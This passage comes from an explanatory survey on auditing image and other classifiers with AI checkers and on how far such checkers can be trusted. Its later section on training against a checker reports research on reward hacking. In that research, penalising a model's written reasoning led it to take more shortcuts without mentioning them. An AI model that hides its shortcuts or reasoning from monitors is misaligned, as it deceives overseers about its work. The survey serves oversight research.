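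The teacher supplies the world knowledge, and it can be a person, a program that compares the edit with a mask of the relevant region, or an "oracle" (a model trained on data without the shortcut). *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) says that in practice the teacher would be an expert, but it uses oracles in its experiments. Outside research, anyone who has such an oracle could use it in place of the faulty model. A newer version in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also allows a teacher that works from pictures sorted into groups in advance.

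A vision-language model could probably act as the teacher for everyday photographs, since it only has to detect whether the hair changed. But it would have to judge hair colour separately from gender, because a teacher with the same shortcut as the classifier would accept the blond man as "not blond", and the repair would fail.

### Agents that design their own experiments

Unlike UNMASK and counterfactual distillation, which follow a fixed procedure, MAIA chooses its own experiments. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues describe it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). They built it on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. A user asks a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and MAIA answers it by writing and running short programs. These can find the 15 pictures that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures or edit existing ones.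 For example, if a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test it with pictures of a bow tie on a child and on a pet. It can also have the results described by a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. The researchers added this to reduce confirmation bias.

MAIA was tested against known answers on 85 artificial neurons built to respond to chosen concepts. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an older method that uses only the pictures that activate a neuron most, in 73% of comparisons, and to human experts' descriptions in 53%.

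A second test used a classifier that had learned to recognise four dog breeds. In its training pictures, each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background, so the background could serve as a shortcut. The test pictures had different backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA experiment on 50 neurons and choose the ones that responded to a breed regardless of the background. MAIA chose 22, and the researchers retrained the last step of the classifier on those alone.

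| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 that MAIA examined | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method from balanced data | 86.5% |

MAIA separated breed from background through its experiments, without seeing data in which the two were balanced. An auditor who has balanced data can do slightly better without an agent.

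MAIA also looked for biases in an ImageNet classifier, but it found only broad weaknesses, and the researchers give examples instead of a score. Its image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. MAIA also drew conclusions from too few pictures and favoured its first idea, and the researchers say people still need to supervise it.

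*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which is built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has to test its own conclusions. In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognises teddy bears better in educational settings. A separate copy of Claude then wrote prompts for pictures of teddy bears with and without such a setting, and an image generator produced them. If the model's scores for the two groups are too similar, SAIA goes back to experimenting. In this example, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its explanation. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

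The researchers built 130 models with planted biases to test SAIA against known answers. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when some attribute was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent. They also beat the best of ten runs of that agent, so the improvement didn't come just from more attempts. When a model required two attributes at once, SAIA found both in four of five cases and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

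SAIA did worse on biases that run against common associations, such as an apron detector biased toward men. Li and colleagues think this is because Claude's own expectations limit what it considers. This is a disadvantage of using world knowledge to choose experiments, because auditors most need help finding the biases that nobody expects. SAIA's explanations of these models still improved with each round of testing.

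SAIA also examined models in real use. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, gives pedestrians higher scores at a crosswalk, which would be dangerous for people who cross elsewhere. It also found that CLIP relies on the classroom to recognise teachers. This is harder to call a fault, because a teacher outside a classroom looks like anyone else, so a lower score may be sensible. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the model to judge whether such a bias is a fault.

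### When the explanation doesn't reveal the shortcut

All of these tests run the explained model on new inputs. A checker that reads only an explanation can't do that, so it depends on the explanation to reveal the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods reveal shortcuts.

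Researchers trained models to estimate the age of bones from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, the pictures in one class always had a planted signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm that a model used the signal, the researchers added it to ordinary pictures that the model had placed in other classes, and counted how often the answer switched to the class linked to the signal. They treated models that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty, and those that switched less than 10% as sound.

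When the tag was in the picture, heat maps usually highlighted it for faulty models, but they often did so for sound models too. A similarity score, where 1 means identical, measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that marks only the tag. For the dog pictures, the simplest heat-map method scored 0.71 on faulty models and 0.76 on sound ones. A checker that saw these maps would correctly say that a tag is a bad reason to name a breed, but it would wrongly conclude that the sound models use the tag as well.

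An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without it. On X-rays of hands without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave noticeably different maps for sound and faulty models (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). But someone auditing a single model has no sound version to compare it with, and nothing in the maps indicates a missing tag. The methods did worst on the blurred background, which was hard to detect from the maps even when the researchers knew to look for it.

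TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a named concept, produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. But when they tested only ordinary medical concepts, sound and faulty models gave similar results.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for a faulty model, for which a lower rating is better.

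| Explanation shown | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those given both TCAV explanations and a warning rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanation methods can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unknown one.

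In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) give a partial answer by testing their suspicion that explanations contain traces of a shortcut that people can't see. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on pictures of simple shapes. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 50%.

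On one set of shapes, heat maps scored between 98.7% and 100%, depending on the planted signal. They stayed above 98% even for pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the linked class, where a person would see nothing unusual. On the other set, heat maps scored 72–83%, and influential training pictures did better, at 80–89%. Concept explanations scored lowest, at 57–74% across both sets.

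Heat maps often contain information about a shortcut, but to extract it, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models they already knew to have the shortcut, and they trained a separate classifier for each planted signal. An auditor with a single model and no idea what is wrong with it has no such examples. Neither does a foundation model that looks at the heat maps. It may know a lot about dogs or bones, but it hasn't learned what this model's maps would look like without the fault.

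The checker can still propose a bias that most of Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not suspect. For example, it may have learned that X-rays often carry hospital tags and suggest testing for one, even if no heat map highlights it. Someone can then run the test without any explanation of the model, by pasting a tag onto X-rays that don't have one and counting how often the model's answer changes, as the researchers did to identify their faulty models.

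## When can the checker itself be trusted?

If a checker suggests testing a model by pasting a hospital tag onto X-rays, the result doesn't depend on the checker's opinion. But many of a checker's other answers are never tested. Someone who asks a vision-language model whether an edit left a person's hair unchanged, or a language model whether a ruler is a good reason to suspect melanoma, usually has to accept the reply. How far they can trust it depends on how often the checker is wrong, and on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the model being explained.

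### Seeing what is usually there

A checker that looks at pictures can misperceive them, or it can ignore what a picture shows and rely on what such pictures normally show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in each picture of a familiar thing and asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. The five models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows how they did on the altered ones.

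| Subject | Alteration | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth stripe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
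| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87% |

The models' average accuracy was 17.05%. In 75.70% of cases, they gave the answer that fits the ordinary version of the subject, such as saying that a five-legged puma has four legs. They scored 50.87% on the illusion questions, which is about what guessing would achieve because those questions have two possible answers.

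The patterned grids help separate the two kinds of failure. Vo and colleagues invented them for the study, so the models could not have memorized the number of dots from the internet. About 43% of the answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells, and another third were wrong in some other way. The models therefore misread small details even when world knowledge cannot mislead them. For the animals, prior knowledge is the better explanation. A simple classifier that used only the output of vision encoders, the parts of such models that process the picture, got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The language part therefore received information about the extra leg, but the answer did not reflect it.

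Counting legs is relevant to auditing a classifier because audits produce odd pictures on purpose. A counterfactual edit may show a blond man where the training data had almost none, or a car without wheels. If a checker has to confirm that the wheels are gone, its knowledge that cars have wheels makes it more likely to miss the change.

Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the picture barely helped, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help much either. Cutting away the background raised accuracy to 38.14%, so it may help to give a checker the relevant crop instead of the whole scene. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar trouble, but both date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. An auditor can test a current model on a few dozen altered pictures from the relevant field.

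### Gaps in what the checker knows

A checker can read a question correctly and still not know enough to answer it, as tests on legal questions show. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 recent models without internet access. Law students and the project's own lawyers wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. On the other 737 questions, which needed a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. This score measures how well an answer matches a reference answer, not the share of answers that were right. About half of the legal norms that the models cited were the wrong norm or did not exist.

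A checker's verdict on a reason may deserve more trust than its explanation of what is wrong with the reason, because giving a verdict is like answering a multiple-choice question, while explaining it is like answering a written one. The quality of the writing is a poor guide to the accuracy of either. Manrique and colleagues also scored how relevant each answer was to its question, and relevance had a rank correlation of −0.46 with correctness. Someone who chose a legal checker because its answers seemed relevant could easily end up with one of the less accurate models.

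A checker's knowledge can be skewed as well as incomplete. In *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026) point out that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants linked to diseases, but 16% of the world's population. They also ran an automated search of the abstracts of 4,514 papers on genes, proteins and other molecular data. Only 2.7% of the abstracts mentioned the ancestry or ethnicity of the people studied, so a model that learns from such abstracts often can't learn to whom a finding applies.

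A checker that has learned mostly from European findings could misjudge models that set doses of warfarin, a common blood thinner. Certain genetic variants explain much of the difference in the dose that European patients need, but considerably less of it in patients of African descent. A dosing model would be right to give these variants little weight for a patient of African descent, but the checker might flag it for doing so, and might approve a model that applies the European rule to everyone. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues cite a review that found widespread gender and racial bias in language models trained on clinical notes, medical literature and guidelines. Their own figures describe the research that models learn from and don't measure how often a checker would make either mistake.

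The agent SAIA had trouble with an apron detector biased toward men, which suggests that social expectations can also narrow an agent's search before it reaches a verdict.

### Shortcuts inside the checker

Foundation models learn from data full of spurious correlations, so a checker may rely on the same kind of shortcut it is meant to find. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in CLIP and in PubMedCLIP, a medical version. "Clever Hans" commonly describes a model that is right for the wrong reasons, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity score between two pictures among pairs of features, one from each picture. This shows which parts of the pictures make the model treat them as alike.

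The medical test combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from an NIH collection with 535 from a newer collection on GitHub, which included the COVID-19 cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, counting both classes equally. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly, but its accuracy was 75.2% on the GitHub X-rays, where it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 cases to text printed on the X-rays.

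The data accounts for part of the 40%. All the COVID-19 cases came from one collection, so telling the collections apart would have helped any classifier. A comparison of CLIP with other foundation models is better evidence that the checker adds bias of its own. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score rested partly on a logo in the corner, while two models trained without text, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The likely cause is that CLIP was trained to match pictures to captions, which is easier for a model that can read text in the picture.

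All three models also responded to the people in pictures of fish and largely ignored the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces. This could mislead an audit like SemanticLens's. If a neuron responds to fish and most of its example pictures show anglers holding their catch, CLIP's embeddings may mainly represent the anglers. The neuron then gets the label "person", and the auditor wrongly concludes that the fish classifier relies on a shortcut. Cropping the pictures tightly around the fish would reduce this risk.

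Kauffmann and colleagues suggest repairing the foundation model itself by removing the parts of an early layer in CLIP that respond most to text. Every system built on the model would benefit. But an auditor might not want this repair, because sensitivity to text probably helps CLIP find neurons for watermarks and copyright tags.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms when faults are rare. Take a classifier that uses 1,000 concepts, of which 50 are spurious, and a checker that is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It flags 45 of the 50 spurious concepts, but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of its 140 alarms, 45 are correct, which is about 32%. The general formula is:

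share of alarms that are correct = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

Here p is the share of concepts that are spurious, h is the share of spurious concepts that the checker flags, and f is the share of sound concepts that it flags.

| Spurious concepts (p) | Spurious concepts flagged (h) | Sound concepts flagged (f) | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
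| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |

Researchers often test a checker on a set where half the cases are faulty. On such a set, 90% of its alarms would be correct, but that share would be much lower on an ordinary model, where faults are rarer. There, flagging fewer sound concepts raises the share far more than catching the last few spurious ones. Raising h from 90% to 99% adds only two percentage points, while lowering f from 10% to 1% adds 51.

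Real checkers may be much worse than this. In the study of plausible explanations described earlier, judges who saw no explanation rejected 42.4% of wrong answers about pictures and 23.3% of right ones. If 5% of a model's reasons were bad and a checker rejected bad and good reasons at those same rates, only about 9% of the reasons it flagged would be bad, less than twice the share among reasons picked at random.

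A share of 32% is still useful, since a reviewer would find a fault in about one in three flagged concepts, compared with one in twenty concepts overall. A second checker could shorten the list further by reviewing the first checker's 140 alarms. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, the second confirms 90% of the 45 correct alarms and only 10% of the 95 false ones, so 81% of the confirmed alarms are correct. But if the second checker repeats 60% of the first's false alarms, only 42% of the confirmed alarms are correct.

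### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The same problem affects the faults that slip through:

chance that both miss a fault = chance that A misses it × chance that B misses it when A has

If A and B each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). If B misses 60% of the faults that A misses, that rises to 6% (0.10 × 0.60). Testing A and B separately would not reveal the difference, because B could still miss 10 out of 100 faults overall, with six among the ten that A misses and four among the 90 that A catches.

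Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

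These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, whereas the 60% in the example above was the chance that B errs when A has. If a checker can only call a reason sensible or spurious, there is only one wrong answer, so two checkers that both err always agree. The percentages do show that many errors have a common source, since independent errors would be spread across the options.

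Models in 2026 still tend to make the same errors. Manrique and colleagues report that, on the questions about Colombian law, models that erred on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. When all 15 models voted, the result was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors weaken any method that counts votes, including the three-of-six rule in the study of audio classifiers.

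*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer. In some of these cases, the models may be right and the answer key wrong. Either way, an auditor without an answer key would have no reason to question a unanimous answer.

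### Judges that favour similar models

*Correlated Errors* also studied models that grade other models without an answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself. A model that checks explanations would probably also accept bad reasons that it shares with the explained model, and reject good ones that it hasn't learned.

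*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the similarity between two models affects the grades one gives the other. Two accurate models often agree because both are often right, so the paper corrects for this with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two such models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right, they both choose the right answer on 0.5 × 0.5 of the questions and the same wrong answer on 0.5 × 0.5 / 9. Their chance agreement is the sum, about 28%. If the two models being compared actually agree on 64% of the questions, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

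Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this reflects real quality, since better models also resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

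Using a checker from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, having the same developer raised the rate at which two models shared a wrong answer by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Public information about models' origins may not show which ones share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

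Shared training data is a particular concern when a checker approves an explanation, because an approval is evidence for a reason only if the checker would probably have objected to a bad one. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 reasons are bad, and that a checker approves 95% of the good ones. If it learned from different material and approves 30% of the bad ones, bad reasons make up 1.6% of everything it approves, down from 5%. If it learned the same spurious links from the same pictures and approves 80% of the bad ones, the share only falls to 4.2%. When a classifier and CLIP have both been trained on thousands of web pictures of ships in harbours, CLIP's approval of "harbour" as a reason is similarly weak evidence. An objection from CLIP would be more informative, because something must have outweighed what the two models have in common.

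### Training a model to pass the check

So far the explained model has had no way to adapt to the checker, but it can adapt if developers use the checker's verdicts to train it. Its score then improves if it stops relying on bad reasons, but also if it keeps relying on them and the explanation no longer reveals them.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this written reasoning as useful to safety researchers, who can read it to look for problems, but warns that it isn't always faithful. One such problem is reward hacking, when a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

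Dragan and Popa (October 2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

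The details come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Over the same training run, features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved a lot when it was in fact cheating more.

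Google analysed one small run outside any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. However, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run with the reasoning hidden, which supports Google's explanation. The check also kept some of its value, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. Some models may not need such training to keep their reasoning clean. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

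Something similar could happen with a loan model. If developers penalise it whenever a checker flags the weight on "poor district", training may shift that weight to the applicant's phone or preferred shop, which carry some of the same information but sound harmless. The repairs that worked in earlier sections avoid this by changing the data. Once plasters are no longer correlated with harmless moles, or "never" with contradictions, the shortcut doesn't improve the model's score, so training has no reason to preserve it in disguise. Developers who do train on a checker's verdicts need a test that isn't used in training, preferably one that measures the model's behaviour.

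### Who checks the checker?

A second model's approval doesn't show that the checker is right, because the second model may also be wrong. That takes evidence that doesn't depend on a model's output, such as whether the checker finds a fault that someone planted on purpose.

To test a checker against known answers, an auditor trains some models with a known shortcut and some without, then measures how often the checker finds the shortcut and how often it objects to a sound model. These rates are h and f in the formula above. A small test leaves them uncertain. A checker that catches all 20 planted biases could still miss 14% of such biases in general, because with that miss rate it would have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. The result also applies only to biases like the planted ones. A checker may do well on Waterbirds because its training data included descriptions of Waterbirds,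 and do much worse on a shortcut that no paper has described. Kim and colleagues add that error rates depend on which judge is paired with which model, and recommend measuring them against known answers for every combination.

Corrupted explanations are an easier control, because nobody has to train a model. The auditor can shuffle the scores among a loan model's features, or reverse a claim so that high oxygen saturation raises the risk of death. A checker that approves the corrupted version as readily as the original isn't evaluating the content. Changing only a patient's ancestry or sex in the question would expose some social biases in the same way, and pictures like those of the five-legged pumas test how accurately a checker reads images. These controls catch indiscriminate approval, but they don't show whether a checker would reject a false explanation that makes as much sense as a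 true one, since shuffling rarely produces such an explanation.

Adding a checker from a different family of models helps most when the checkers disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong and a person knows where to look. Agreement is less informative, for the reasons above. An auditor can test candidate checkers on questions with known answers and choose two that are accurate but err on different questions, rather than relying on company names. Such pairs may be rare, since the most accurate models tend to be the most alike. A fixed list of rules, or a program that inspects the text, would probably share fewer weaknesses with the first checker than another language model would.

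Giving the checker documents to consult helps fill gaps in its knowledge. With the Colombian civil code at hand, it wouldn't have to recall an article, and a simple search could confirm that the article exists. The checker can still misread the text or apply the wrong rule. Manrique and colleagues cite a study of two commercial tools for American lawyers, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which look up sources before answering and still gave incorrect answers 17–33% of the time. Documents also have gaps. Searching the medical literature won't reveal a difference between populations that nobody has studied, or how one hospital treated its asthma patients.

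Interventions on the explained model, such as UNMASK's edits, can refute a checker's theory about which features the model uses, even if many other checkers share that theory. But if a checker writes or approves the edits, its errors can still affect the result. Interventions also don't show whether the model should use a feature.

People have to judge whether the checker can be trusted, and they can review only a sample. How much the sample reveals depends on what it's compared with. Manrique and colleagues used a language model to grade written answers and had experts score answers without knowing which model had produced them. The two rankings of the models were very similar, with a correlation above 0.88. This supports using the grader to compare models, but a grader can rank models correctly and still be wrong about many single answers. For most areas of law, only one specialist reviewed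 the reference answers, so nobody measured how often two specialists would have agreed. Experts can also reject a reason that is correct but unfamiliar, as they might with AlphaZero's moves.

A small random sample may contain too few rare faults to estimate how often a checker misses them. To check their automated search, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues had people annotate 40 randomly chosen papers without seeing its results. The search tended to overlook demographic information but seldom invented any. But if only about 3% of abstracts mention ancestry, a sample of 40 contains about one that does, which isn't enough to estimate how often the search misses ancestry. A random sample of explanations that a checker has approved has the same problem if few of them are faulty. An auditor can oversample explanations on which two checkers disagreed, as long as the estimate of the overall error rate weights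 each group's results by the group's size. Some of the sample should still come from explanations that both checkers approved, since any faults that both missed will be in that group.
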